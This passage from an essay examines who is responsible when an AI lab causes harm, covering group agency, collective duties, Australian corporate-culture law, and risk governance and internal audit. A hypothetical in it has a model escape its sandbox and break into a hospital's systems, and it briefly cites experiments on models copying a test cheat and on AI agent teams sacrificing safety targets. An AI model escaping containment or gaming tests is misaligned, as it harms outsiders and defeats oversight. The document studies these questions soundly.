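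At a lab, the evidence would be documents that state who may start a run and whose approval makes the decision official. An investigator should also trace several past runs, because organization charts often show how a company is supposed to work rather than how it does. If clause 5 lets the head of research grant waivers but the chief executive settles them all by text message, the chart is a poor guide to who acts for the company.

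The philosopher Christian List judges whether a group is an agent by how it functions. According to his *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an agent has something that works like beliefs and something that works like goals, and can act on its beliefs to pursue its goals. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. A lab could meet them with official risk assessments it relies on, priorities it funds, and the power to start and stop training.

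List thinks this is more than a figure of speech, because social scientists can't explain what some organised groups do without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as pursuing profit, for instance, and political scientists modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. Pedestrians on a street don't count as a group agent, and neither do striking workers, who cooperate but remain separate agents. For a lab, the evidence would be behaviour that persists when the people change. If three successive heads of research delay runs while objections are unresolved, even though one of them privately thinks the practice is silly, the company's policy explains the pattern better than their opinions do.

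The philosopher Margaret Gilbert starts with two people going for a walk together. On her account, they have a joint commitment once each has openly shown that they are ready to do it. Neither can cancel it alone, and if one wanders off, the other is entitled to complain. At a lab, evidence of a joint commitment would include remarks like "We agreed to wait for her" and a belief that people need the others' consent to drop out. A lead who says "I've changed my mind about waiting" and considers the matter closed doesn't see the practice as a joint commitment.

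Gilbert's idea fits small teams well. Two leads who informally promise to pause their runs if the other objects have a joint commitment, but they have no organisation chart and hardly any shared beliefs or goals beyond the promise. Philosophers disagree about whether such a pair is an agent. In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins follows Carol Rovane in setting a higher bar. They hold that a group agent exists only where there is a commitment to making the group's beliefs, preferences and other attitudes fit together, even if the group hasn't yet succeeded. On this view, what a lab does when its own judgements conflict helps show whether it is an agent.

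### A committee that contradicts itself

Judgements can conflict even if everyone involved is reasoning well. Suppose the lab's policy allows a launch only if the tests are valid and the safeguards hold, and a committee of three votes as follows:

| | Are the tests valid? | Do the safeguards hold? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
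| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but a committee that follows the majority on every question believes that both requirements are met and still refuses to launch.

Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, where one majority might find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant breached it, while a third finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that reasons together about connected questions.

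The committee launches if it votes on the two requirements and accepts what follows from the results, but not if it votes only on whether to launch. So an outsider who knew all nine answers the members gave would still need to know the committee's procedure to know its view.

Majority voting isn't the only procedure with this trouble. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee sound group judgements while also meeting three modest-looking conditions:

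- It works for every combination of views that rational members might hold.
- It gives every member the same weight.
- It treats every statement the same way, so that the group's judgement on a statement depends only on which members accept it.

"Sound" here means that the group takes a position on every statement, doesn't contradict itself, and accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts.

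Exactly two members of this committee accept each of three statements: "the tests are valid", "the safeguards hold", and "the requirements are not both met". A procedure that treats members alike and statements alike must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. Rejecting all three is also contradictory, because rejecting the third means accepting that both requirements are met, which implies that the tests are valid.

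A real committee therefore has to give something up. It could vote only on the requirements and let the answers decide the launch, but then this launch would go ahead although two of the three members oppose it. With three requirements, a committee could even approve a launch that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker thinks a different condition is unmet, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet each condition passes by two votes to one.

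Voting only on the launch avoids this, but the committee then has no agreed reason for its decision, and the engineers won't know what to fix. A chair could settle the conflict, but that would give one member more weight than the rest. The members could also keep talking until they can be ranked from most to least confident. This would happen if Carla came to doubt the safeguards as well, and the majority's answers would then match those of Ben, who would be in the middle. But discussion can't guarantee this, and it may just wear down whoever has doubts.

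A large enough supermajority would also prevent contradictions. If the committee votes on three statements, each must need the support of more than two-thirds of the members to pass. Fewer than a third then reject each statement that passes, so even if all three pass, at least one member accepts all of them. Since that member's views are consistent, the three statements can't contradict each other. A committee of nine would need seven votes, and a committee of three would have to be unanimous.

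List and Pettit worry that groups with such high thresholds would rarely decide anything. This seems less of a problem for launches, because the lab can treat "undecided" as "don't launch yet".

A company's norms can likewise differ from its employees' opinions. In the invented survey, most research staff thought a run should wait for an answer. That is good evidence of what the staff think, but it doesn't show that the company has adopted the objection norm, which it could do even if most of them opposed it. To find the company's position, one has to read its policies, minutes and decisions, and know which of them count.

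The conflict can also build up over months. Suppose the board adopts clause 2 in January. In June, the head of safety rules that an objection to the autumn run remains unanswered, and in September a group of executives votes to start the run. A company that notices the conflict can answer the objection, cancel the run or openly waive the clause. Any of these would be evidence that the company treats the norm as its own. If nobody notices the conflict, the norm exists only in the policy register.

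### The company, the safety team and the researchers

An established AI company usually meets all of these conditions for agency. It has officers with defined powers, acts on its assessments, and makes some effort to keep its policies consistent. Internal disagreement doesn't disqualify it. List points out that a group agent's members can fight over its direction and still produce behaviour that only makes sense as the group's. The company can also have duties that it never adopted. For example, it ought not to endanger outsiders with a faulty sandbox, whatever is in its policy register.

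Whether a safety team can hold a duty depends on how it works. If its members meet to agree on positions and someone files objections in the team's name, the team is a small agent with limited powers, and its duties can't exceed those powers. It can have a duty to review large training runs and object to the dangerous ones, but not to prevent a run that the training lead is free to start regardless. Some safety teams are just people who share a manager and work on separate projects. Saying that such a team should have objected means only that one or more of its members should have.

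The informal community of safety researchers, who work at different companies but read one another's papers and go to the same conferences, is a weaker candidate for holding a duty. They may well share norms and think badly of anyone who runs a reckless experiment. But they have no procedure for reaching a decision, no one who can speak for them and no agreed list of members. Someone who announces that "the community has decided" something is usually reporting a popular opinion. Collins allows that some large movements may contain a commitment to rational unity, so this could change, but shared opinions alone would not be enough.

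The industry has the same problem on a larger scale.

### The case against duties for unorganised groups

Collins's case is interesting because she concedes a good deal to the other side. She thinks that large unorganised groups have real abilities. The participants in a market can standardise the price of milk, for example, though none of them could do it alone and nobody planned it. By the same reasoning, AI companies may together be able to make careful testing normal throughout the industry. But Collins argues that they don't have a duty as a group to do so:

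1. Groups that aren't agents cannot make decisions.
2. Only something that can make decisions can have a duty.
3. Therefore, groups that aren't agents cannot have duties.

Her fellow philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith goes further and denies that such groups have even the abilities.

Collins defends the first premise by looking at cases in which an unorganised group might seem to have decided something. In one, every member makes the same decision. The petition that OpenAI employees signed is similar, because hundreds of them endorsed the same opinion. Each signatory had the final say over their own signature, and saying that the employees decided as a group adds nothing to the explanation that each of them decided.

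In another case, members argue until they agree. Researchers on an internet forum might all persuade one another to stop publishing a dangerous technique. Each still decides for themselves, even one who says "I'll do whatever the rest of you do".

Collins argues that even conditional promises, such as "We'll pause if you pause", don't amount to a group decision. They are the hardest case for her, because neither company's promise has any effect without the other's. She gives an example from traffic. Suppose I resolve to turn left if the car in front does. Both drivers' decisions help cause my turn, but we haven't made a group decision. This seems too easy a case, because the other driver doesn't know about my resolution. Collins accepts that public promises made in response to each other are different, but she still thinks that exchanging them is a cause of each party's behaviour and not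 itself a decision.

Her second premise rests on what duties are for. They guide action, and people use them to make demands and give advice, which makes sense only if the recipient can decide how to respond. Collins imagines a voice from the sky ordering humanity to halt climate change. Anyone who heard it would think the task was far beyond them, and the order wouldn't tell them what to do next.

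### The case for shared duties

Several philosophers think this excuses unorganised groups too easily. In an example from *Distributing Collective Obligation* (Aas 2015), only the guards of the Roman emperor Caligula could remove him, and only by killing him. They are under surveillance, so they can't plan together. No guard is obliged to strike first, because an attempt that the others didn't join would end horribly. Yet it seems that the guards as a group ought to act.

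Aas argues that the group can have a duty on two conditions. Each member must have a duty to be ready to act if the others will, and that readiness must make it likely enough that the group will act. The group doesn't need to be organised beforehand. A guard who doubts that the others would help may wait, but one who wouldn't join in even if they did is already at fault.

On Aas's view, each AI company would have to be ready to pause if the rest became willing, even if it is right that pausing alone would be pointless because its rivals would carry on. Without that duty, none of the companies would seem to have done anything wrong, since each could give the same excuse. Outsiders could look for evidence of readiness, such as a tested procedure for stopping a run, customer contracts that allow for delays, and a public statement of what the company would need to see from the others.

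Collins doubts that the members of huge groups have the individual duties that Aas starts from. Her doubt is plausible for the world's billions of carbon emitters, but less so for the dozen or so companies that publish safety frameworks, all of which have lawyers and managers who could prepare for a pause.

Anne Schwenkenbecher defends joint duties, which several people hold together without forming an agent. If two strangers find someone trapped under a beam that neither can lift alone, it would be odd to say that neither has any duty to lift it. Collins accepts that joint duties may be plausible for pairs, and Schwenkenbecher accepts that ordinary citizens' duties to solve problems like world poverty are often collective "only in a very weak sense". They disagree less than their slogans suggest, and whether a joint duty is plausible depends largely on the size of the group and the difficulty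 of the task.

The AI industry is an intermediate case. If a dozen companies were told to retest their sandboxes after every software update, each would know what to do, but they would have a dozen separate duties rather than one shared duty. If they were told to slow down together, no company would know how far to slow down, or what to do if a competitor refused. So Collins's objection still mostly applies to tasks that companies can only carry out together.

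Felix Pinkert thinks that a joint duty needs only a joint ability, and Bill Wringe thinks that even humanity as a whole can have duties. These views are appealing partly because a shared duty explains why members should contribute at all. In *So What's My Part?*, Schulz (2023) gives the example of climate change, where one person's lifetime emissions arguably make no difference. If a person's duty to cut emissions depended only on the effect of their own cuts, nobody would have one. Following Wringe, Schulz thinks that each person's duty exists because of the duty they share.

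However, Schulz explains why a shared duty doesn't by itself determine each member's share. The guests at a birthday party may together have a claim to the whole cake, but that claim doesn't settle how big each slice should be. Suppose six AI companies ought to build a shared testing centre that costs $60 million. They could split the cost equally, at $10 million each, or in proportion to computing power, in which case a company with half the total would pay $30 million. They could also charge more to whichever company has caused the most trouble. The duty to build the centre is compatible with all three, so the companies need a further principle of fairness and somebody to apply it.

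Collins, on the other side of the dispute, reaches a similar conclusion, since she thinks each agent has a duty arising from the harm the group could prevent. In practice, both sides would tell individual companies to act. A regulator or auditor doesn't need to settle the dispute but should avoid sentences like "the industry must improve its testing", because no one in particular has to respond to them.

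### Duties to organise

If an unorganised industry can't have a duty, perhaps its members have a duty to organise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* raises this as an open question for cases where no existing group can act, and also asks what the duty would be based on. One natural basis is the harm an organised group could prevent.

The duty is attractive because a company can carry it out alone. A company that can't slow down the industry by itself can still announce that it will adopt a test if three rivals do, answer a rival's offer, or help fund a body that sets common rules. These steps demand much less of a company than pausing a large training run, so it has less excuse for skipping them.

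The companies might also fail to organise, even if all of them are willing in principle, because none wants to go first or accept a competitor's draft. If a disaster follows, the worst that each can be accused of is neglecting to send letters and attend meetings, which sounds feeble next to the harm. Defenders of group duties want to say that the companies failed together to prevent it. That sounds closer to the truth, but it doesn't follow that the industry was an agent.

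Creating an industry forum doesn't automatically create an agent. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors have made similar commitments, but those commitments don't give them a way to decide anything together. A forum where safety staff compare notes every month is closer to Collins's internet debate than to an agent. To become an agent, a forum would need a procedure for reaching positions, people who can act on them, and some commitment to resolving conflicts between its past and current decisions.

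Even then, the agent is the forum, not the industry. If the forum can only publish guidance, it can have a duty to publish good guidance and correct its mistakes, but not a duty to make its members follow it. If the members give it power to inspect them and expel those who break the rules, its duties grow accordingly. Companies that never joined remain outside the forum. Still, such a forum could give the industry a rule-giver for its members' shared norms, which it has lacked. It would also need a sensible voting procedure, since six companies can run into the same problem as Ana, Ben and Carla.

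### Whether blaming the group excuses its members

People at a lab might welcome the idea that the company is responsible, because it would relieve them of responsibility. Some philosophers object to collective responsibility on roughly these grounds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their complaint that it violates principles of individual responsibility and fairness. It could also be unfair in the opposite way, if a fine on the company costs the researcher who objected to the run as much as the lead who started it.

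Looking only for guilty individuals is also risky, because it can miss failures that run through a whole organization. In 1987, the passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. List describes how an inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures. But the law focused on individual fault, and nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster.

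When a company causes harm, everyone involved may have made only a small mistake, so the blame they deserve falls short of what one person would deserve for causing the same harm. List calls this a responsibility gap. Holding the company responsible as well can fill the gap, and it also puts pressure on the only party that can change the procedures.

In List's view, this doesn't excuse the members, who remain answerable if they enacted the group's decision, authorised it or designed the procedure that produced it. In the case of the run that started with an objection open, the lead enacted the decision. If the head of research knew about the run and let it continue, that was a form of authorisation. The drafters of the clauses are also partly answerable, because clause 6 has the computing manager compare the log with current runs only once a day, in the morning, so a run that starts at noon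 can continue unnoticed until the next day. A colleague in the policy team who had never heard of the run did none of these things and isn't to blame.

French and the business ethicist Patricia Werhane went further, claiming that some corporate responsibility can't be assigned to individuals even in principle. Garrett (1989) doubts that anyone has shown this. He may be right, since it is hard to prove that no investigator, however patient, would find enough individual fault. But the case for holding companies responsible doesn't depend on their claim. Investigators often can't trace all the fault in practice, and a company that knows this has a reason to keep it unclear who is responsible for what.

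The worry about excuses is therefore mainly practical. "It was a systemic failure" can be an accurate diagnosis or a way to protect the people who built the system. A lab can make it harder to use as protection by recording beforehand who may start, approve and waive runs, although which of them should answer for what is partly a question of company law.

### Groups that include AI systems

All of this assumes that people make a lab's decisions. If one AI agent instead wrote the replies to objections, a second judged whether they were adequate, and a third started the run, it would be less clear whether the company was to blame for a bad reply.

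Storrs-Fox argues in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* that a company that includes AI systems might not be culpable for serious harm it causes. We don't consider a dog morally guilty for dirtying the carpet, because it has no grasp of right and wrong. Companies do have such a grasp, through the people in them. Storrs-Fox thinks that present and near-future AI systems lack it, so a company is culpable for an action only if its human members were in a position to apply their moral understanding to that action. Having people elsewhere in the company is not enough if they play no suitable part in the decision.

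Storrs-Fox argues that blaming the humans as a group may not work, because they may not form a group of the right kind. A company's left-handed employees don't have goals of their own as a group or act as a unit, and replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents wouldn't change that. The mixed group of humans and AI agents could be the only group agent.

This argument uncomfortably implies that a company could reduce its own culpability by automating its riskiest decisions. List's point about design limits that reduction, because the people who chose to let AI agents approve runs are answerable for that choice, and so is the company if it made the choice through its board. But they would be answerable for setting up a careless system, which may seem a smaller fault than approving the run that caused the harm.

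The argument also depends on what AI systems can understand, and Storrs-Fox was writing about the systems of around 2024. One recent model in Vaid's experiments always reported the faulty test instead of copying an accepted cheat. That might reflect some understanding of why cheating is wrong, or only a well-trained habit of following instructions. List is more open to the idea that AI systems could themselves be responsible. He suggests viewing companies as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. He would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if their builders had made them capable of moral agency or somebody else had agreed to take on the liability.

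Storrs-Fox prefers to keep AI agents inside groups that contain people. When an AI agent acts as a member of a company, its action is also the company's, so there is at least somebody to hold responsible, provided people are in the right places. He doesn't specify the places, but at the invented lab the obvious ones are clause 4, where the head of safety judges disputed answers, and clause 5, where the head of research grants waivers, because both involve deciding whether a danger is acceptable. Having a person there wouldn't be enough if, for example, the head of safety approved 200 AI-written replies a day and so couldn't read them with much care.

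## How a company is held responsible for its culture, and who inside answers for it

A head of safety who approves 200 AI-written replies a day may never learn that one of them was wrong. If a dangerous run went ahead because of that reply, a court would struggle to determine who at the lab knew about the danger. Criminal courts had this problem with large companies long before AI. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as intending a harm or knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Even if a company can have such a state of mind, as philosophers have argued, a prosecutor still has to prove that it did.

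### Why it is hard to find a guilty executive

English and Australian courts traditionally attributed to a company the knowledge and intentions of someone senior enough to be its "directing mind and will", usually a director. This works well for a small business whose owner makes every decision.

Prosecutors find it hard to prove fault in large companies, which is partly why most companies that face prosecution are small, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Corporate Criminal Responsibility* (2020). Directors of a large company leave most decisions to its business units. The people who make a decision often don't carry it out themselves, and they may not write it down. Several people may also each contribute part of an offence. At an AI lab, the head of research might set a launch date and a training lead might start the run. An engineer might know that a sandbox test is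 out of date but be unable to stop the run, while the head of research, who could stop it, doesn't know about the danger.

The traditional rule also rewards executives for not asking questions. A head of research who never opens the objection log can truthfully say they didn't know what was in it.

Many Australian statutes use a broader rule, under which the state of mind of any employee acting within their authority counts as the company's. This makes it easier to convict large companies, but a prosecutor still needs one person who had the entire required state of mind. A company that did its best to prevent the offence could also be guilty because of one employee, unless the statute gives it a defence.

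### Australia's law on corporate culture

Section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code lets prosecutors use a company's culture as evidence of its state of mind. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence* gives the full text with a commentary. Under subsection 1, a company has the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. Subsection 2 lists four ways to prove that it did:

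| Paragraph | What the prosecutor proves | Example at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The board committed or permitted the offence | The directors tell training leads to go ahead with an illegal run |
| (b) | A "high managerial agent" committed or permitted it | The head of research tells them to |
| (c) | The company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" breaches of the law in question | Leads often start illegal runs, and nobody minds |
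| (d) | The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey that law | Nobody has ever made leads take the law seriously |

A high managerial agent is someone whose duties are so important that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent the company's policy. Under subsection 3, the company can defend itself against paragraph (b) by proving that it took proper care to prevent the offence. It has no such defence against the two paragraphs on culture, presumably because a company that tolerated an offence can't have taken proper care to prevent it.

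Under subsection 4, a court assessing a company's culture can consider whether a high managerial agent had authorised a similar offence before, and whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably believed that such an agent would have allowed it. That belief is close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation, but it concerns the opinions of superiors rather than colleagues. Subsection 5 prevents prosecutors from using a director's or senior manager's recklessness to prove an offence that requires intention or knowledge.

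Subsection 6 defines corporate culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice", either throughout the company or in the part where the offence took place. Legally, a training team can therefore have its own culture. According to the Attorney-General's Department, prosecutors can present evidence that a company's unwritten rules permitted a breach, whatever its official documents said.

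An example from the drafting of the law would worry an AI lab with fixed launch dates. Employees know that they will lose their jobs if they miss the production schedule, and that they can meet it only by illegally removing the safety guards from their machines. The company is guilty of intentionally breaking the safety law, even though nobody ordered them to remove the guards.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company can be guilty under section 12.3 if no individual is. The legal scholar Eric Colvin thinks it can, because the fault may lie in the culture alone. The Attorney-General's Department disagrees. In its example, a construction company doesn't enforce its safety standards, and a crane driver breaks them and kills a colleague. The company may well be guilty of manslaughter through negligence, but if a poor safety culture were enough to prove intention, it would also be guilty of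 murder. The department concludes that only the crane driver's state of mind can distinguish murder from manslaughter.

That is a serious objection to Colvin's reading, but the department's own reading brings back much of the original problem because it still requires a guilty person, even though that person no longer has to be senior.

### One known trial

Prosecutors have rarely used the provisions on culture. In 2020, the Australian Law Reform Commission knew of one case in which a court had considered them, although federal prosecutors said they were relying on the idea in others. A Tasmanian court heard that case in 2015. The prosecution accused the company Mures Fishing of dishonestly influencing a public official and argued that it had failed to maintain a culture of compliance. The judge told the jury to acquit because section 12.3 covers intention, knowledge and recklessness but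 doesn't mention dishonesty. He also thought it curious that the definition allowed a single rule or policy to count as a corporate culture.

Parliament kept the idea out of the main statutes on companies and competition, where prosecutors might have used it most, so the scarcity of cases doesn't show that the idea is bad. But it is also difficult to use, because a jury has to infer the company's permission from its culture, and then a state of mind from that permission, and be sure of each step beyond reasonable doubt.

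The Australian Law Reform Commission gave the government two options. The first was to keep paragraph (c), reword the section to make clear that no individual has to be guilty of the whole offence, and define culture by "attitudes, policies, rules" in the plural. This option would also remove paragraph (d), because the Commission thought it wrong to ask a jury to be certain that a company had failed to create a culture that never existed. That objection seems a little too strict, since a prosecutor could show that nobody trained the leads, checked their runs or disciplined anyone. It would be harder to show that doing all this would have created a culture that "required compliance".

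The second option was to replace the whole section with the broader rule about employees and give companies a defence if they had taken reasonable precautions. Lawyers know that rule well, but the Commission acknowledged that it doesn't work if no single person had the whole guilty state of mind.

Australian courts are more comfortable considering culture when they set a penalty than when they decide guilt. They look for more than the appearance of compliance. In a 2020 case about the financial company AMP, a judge said that a culture of compliance takes more than expensive systems and people with "governance" in their job titles "declaiming platitudes".

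### Reading a company's intentions from its systems

In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, the legal scholar Elise Bant (2025) proposes "systems intentionality", a way to prove a company's state of mind without finding a guilty employee or judging its culture as a whole. Companies have no minds, so they pursue their purposes through systems of conduct, policies and practices. Bant argues that a court can work out what a company knows and intends by examining those systems.

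She compares this to watching somebody cook. If a cook follows a cake recipe, we can tell that they mean to bake a cake, even if a helper who beats the eggs is daydreaming or secretly hopes the cake will fail. If the cook claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes, they may have made a mistake. But if they produce pancakes every week and never change the recipe, it is reasonable to conclude that they want to make pancakes.

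The steps a company leaves out are therefore evidence of what it intends. Suppose the invented lab did use a scheduling system that clears a run after any reply, even "thanks, noted", but says it meant to require a proper answer. Bant would have the lab prove that this was a mistake, because a system seldom works smoothly for months by accident. If the lab had known about the fault for a year and not fixed it, a court would have little reason to believe its explanation.

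Bant distinguishes between intending to run a system and intending its results. The lab intends runs to start without proper answers, but it doesn't necessarily intend a model to escape. To decide whether it does, a court would have to consider how likely an escape was and whether the lab had taken other precautions.

The approach suits automated work, since a court can examine a program's default settings instead of looking for a person who made each decision. It suits gradual drift less well. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers grew used to damaged seals through a series of steps that each looked reasonable, and it seems wrong to say that NASA intended the result from the beginning. Bant's emphasis on repetition helps, because the longer a practice goes on, the more chances an organisation has to notice and correct it. But she doesn't specify how long drift must continue before it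 counts as a choice.

### The college that dropped its checks

In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), two judges of the High Court of Australia used reasoning of this kind. The company ran Captain Cook College, which offered online vocational courses that students paid for with government loans. Melbourne Law School's *Corporate wrongdoers more likely to face justice* describes how the college hired marketers who used gifts such as free laptops to tempt people to enrol. At first the college had procedures for screening out people who couldn't take on the study, but it abandoned these procedures after recruiters complained of earning less. Students ran up large debts for courses they never started, and the college's profits rose from $326,000 to $18.9 million.

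The court unanimously held that the college had acted unconscionably, which Australian consumer law forbids. The college knew what the checks were for and removed them anyway. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* notes that this was enough for the finding, without evidence that the people who removed the checks wanted students to suffer.

Justice Gordon cited Bant's work and wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems". Justice Edelman also cited Bant but described a company as acting through a system built "with the authority of senior persons controlling the company", whereas Gordon thought a system could also "develop organically as a practice".

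The difference between the two judges' views matters a great deal for informal norms. The objection norm developed organically, and so would a harmful norm of ignoring objections. On Gordon's view, either norm could be evidence of what a lab intends, whereas on Edelman's, a court might first have to find a senior person who had authorised the norm, and there may be no such person. Bant prefers Gordon's view because Edelman's would let a company escape responsibility by claiming that its senior officers hadn't noticed a long-standing practice. This seems right, at least for practices that the company trains people in or rewards with bonuses.

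Bant thinks Australian company law is going through a "quiet revolution", but she is describing the success of her own theory. Only two of the seven judges set out the approach, though Bant thinks two more arguably supported Gordon's reasoning. The case also concerned civil consumer law, so it doesn't settle how a criminal court would treat a company's systems.

### Offences of failing to prevent a crime

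Legislators can also make a company liable without requiring proof of what it intended. Under the United Kingdom's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if somebody working for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The prosecutor has to prove the bribe, but not that anyone senior knew about it. It is sensible to make the company prove that its procedures were adequate, because it has the evidence and the prosecutor doesn't. Australia adopted a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024.

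The disadvantage is that a company can be held responsible for a milder offence than it deserves. In 2017, Rolls-Royce settled a case about bribery in several countries. Some of the charges were for failing to prevent bribery, because no senior employee had been involved in those bribes. Sir Brian Leveson, the judge who approved the settlement, considered this offence less serious than bribery itself. In one instance, the main employee dealing with a corrupt customer resigned, and the remaining employees carried on as before. A practice that continues after the person running it leaves looks like the company's way of doing business, and Bant's approach would let a court treat it that way.

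### An ignored objection under each approach

Legislators didn't write any of these laws for AI labs, so this case is only an illustration. Suppose it were a crime to recklessly let an AI model break into other people's computers. At the invented lab, a researcher objects on Friday that nobody has retested the sandbox. A colleague replies "thanks, noted", and the scheduling system marks the run as cleared. The training lead realises the danger is real but starts the run on Monday, and the model escapes and breaks into a hospital's computers. The directors and the head of research have heard nothing about the objection. In the past year, leads have started three other runs without a proper answer to an objection, and nobody has complained.

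| Approach | What would decide the case | Is the lab guilty? |
|---|---|---|
| Directing mind and will | Whether a director or top executive knew of the danger | No |
| Section 12.3 | Whether the training team's culture tolerated this kind of crime | Possibly |
| Systems intentionality | Whether the lab's normal way of working let runs start regardless of danger | Probably |
| Failure to prevent | Whether the lab can prove that its procedures were adequate | Very probably |

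The result under section 12.3 is uncertain because ignoring an objection isn't itself a crime. The prosecutor would have to show that the team tolerated reckless danger to outsiders, not merely unanswered messages. The three earlier runs would help the prosecutor if the objections to them were also about sandboxes. The lab's lawyers would point to the survey in which 102 of 120 staff said that runs should wait. The prosecutor could reply that the law applies to the culture of the part of the company where the offence took place, and that the lead had good reason to think the head of research wouldn't mind.

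If failing to prevent this crime were an offence, the lab would cite its seven clauses as proof that it had adequate procedures. It would then have to explain why its scheduling system accepted "thanks, noted", contrary to clause 4, and why nobody fixed this after the first three runs.

The results change if the lead trusted the "cleared" label and didn't realise anything was wrong. Nobody has then committed the crime, so the lab hasn't failed to prevent it. On the Attorney-General's Department's reading, section 12.3 wouldn't make the lab guilty either. Only Colvin's reading or systems intentionality could, on the ground that the lab kept using a system that cleared every run. Informal norms are most dangerous in this situation, because people behave normally and don't feel reckless.

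By contrast, if the lab's system had worked properly for years and this lead had secretly bypassed it, the lab would probably have a good defence under every approach in the table. It should have one, because a company can't guarantee that no employee will ever break its rules.

### Who inside the company answers

When a company is liable, some of its executives may be too. According to Johnson Winter Slattery (2024), the court in the college's case also held Mr Wills liable, because he knew the essential facts about the college's conduct and took part in it. He was chief operating officer of the college's parent company and, for part of the time, the college's acting chief executive. But the head of research in the illustration knew nothing, so a rule like this would not make them liable.

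A lab can prevent that excuse by deciding in advance who has to know. Measure 8.1 of the AI Office's Code of Practice asks signatories to define who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the company. It describes four responsibilities:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company manages the risks.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research, manage its risks and the response to serious incidents. They give parts of this job to the managers below them.
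- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners, keeps watch on them and carries out risk assessments. This executive must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance:** somebody such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

The Code presumes that a company that assigns the responsibilities in this way has fulfilled the measure, though companies may fulfill it in other ways. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as having one board member take on the oversight.

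Making the head of research the owner of the risks gives responsibility to the person who controls the schedule and can stop a run. If the safety department owned the risks, the head of research could treat them as another department's problem. The head of research also has the most to gain from speed, and the Code deals with this conflict of interest by having a separate executive monitor the risks.

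Measure 8.2 adds that people with these responsibilities need appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a head of safety who has to borrow the training team's machines to retest a sandbox has to wait until that team has finished with them.

The invented lab could divide up the objection norm like this:

| Who | Responsibility | Job |
|---|---|---|
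| Board's risk committee | Oversight | Reviews waivers and breaches every quarter, and advises the board on changes to the clauses |
| Head of research | Ownership | Makes sure that leads obey the clauses, and explains breaches and waivers to the committee |
| Training lead | Part of ownership | Holds the run until somebody has answered the objection |
| Head of safety | Support and monitoring | Decides disputes about answers, and supervises the computing manager's daily check |
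| Head of internal audit | Assurance | Tests whether all this works, and reports to the committee |

Drawing up the table reveals some conflicts of interest. If the computing manager worked for the head of research, clause 7 would require them to stop their own boss's project, so they should report to the head of safety. The head of safety also has a conflict, because the safety team will write many of the answers and its head would be judging their own staff's work. Somebody else should decide those disputes, but not the internal auditor, who would later have to audit the decision.

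The table also leaves out colleagues' disapproval, which no executive can take over. The lab can at least make somebody responsible for checking whether it still exists. For example, the head of safety could run the staff survey every year and report the results to the board, including answers about what people think their colleagues expect.

### Internal auditors

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check how an organisation manages its risks and report directly to its board. The role dates from the 1930s, and most large banks and listed companies have internal auditors. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that AI developers use internal auditors to provide the assurance the Code calls for. They found little evidence that developers' existing checks, which mostly test particular models or information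 security, covered how the whole company is run.

Their proposal divides auditing into three levels. Auditors could examine models, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous capabilities are sound; the systems around the models, such as access controls and monitoring; or governance, including who can delay a release and who can overrule them. The objection norm belongs mostly to governance, but an auditor should also check the scheduling system, since a fault there could make the seven clauses useless.

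Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest kind and the slowest to go out of date, because companies seldom change their official structures. An audit of unwritten practice can go out of date sooner, because the practice can collapse within a month while the organisation chart stays the same. The paper also reports that developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three launches. A thorough annual audit with a short check before each launch would suit unwritten norms better.

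A developer could employ all its auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but they have a harder time being independent, particularly in a company its founders still dominate. The paper favours a mixture, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and gives them only the access they need. This is a reasonable compromise if the board, not the chief executive, decides whether the head of audit keeps their job.

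The proposal relies on experience from other industries because AI developers have little of their own. Banks had internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis, but having auditors doesn't guarantee that anyone listens to them.

### What teams of AI agents do without a safety lead

Assigning these jobs assumes that people will otherwise leave a problem to somebody else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents do so by comparing a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers.

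In one task, the agents wrote a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

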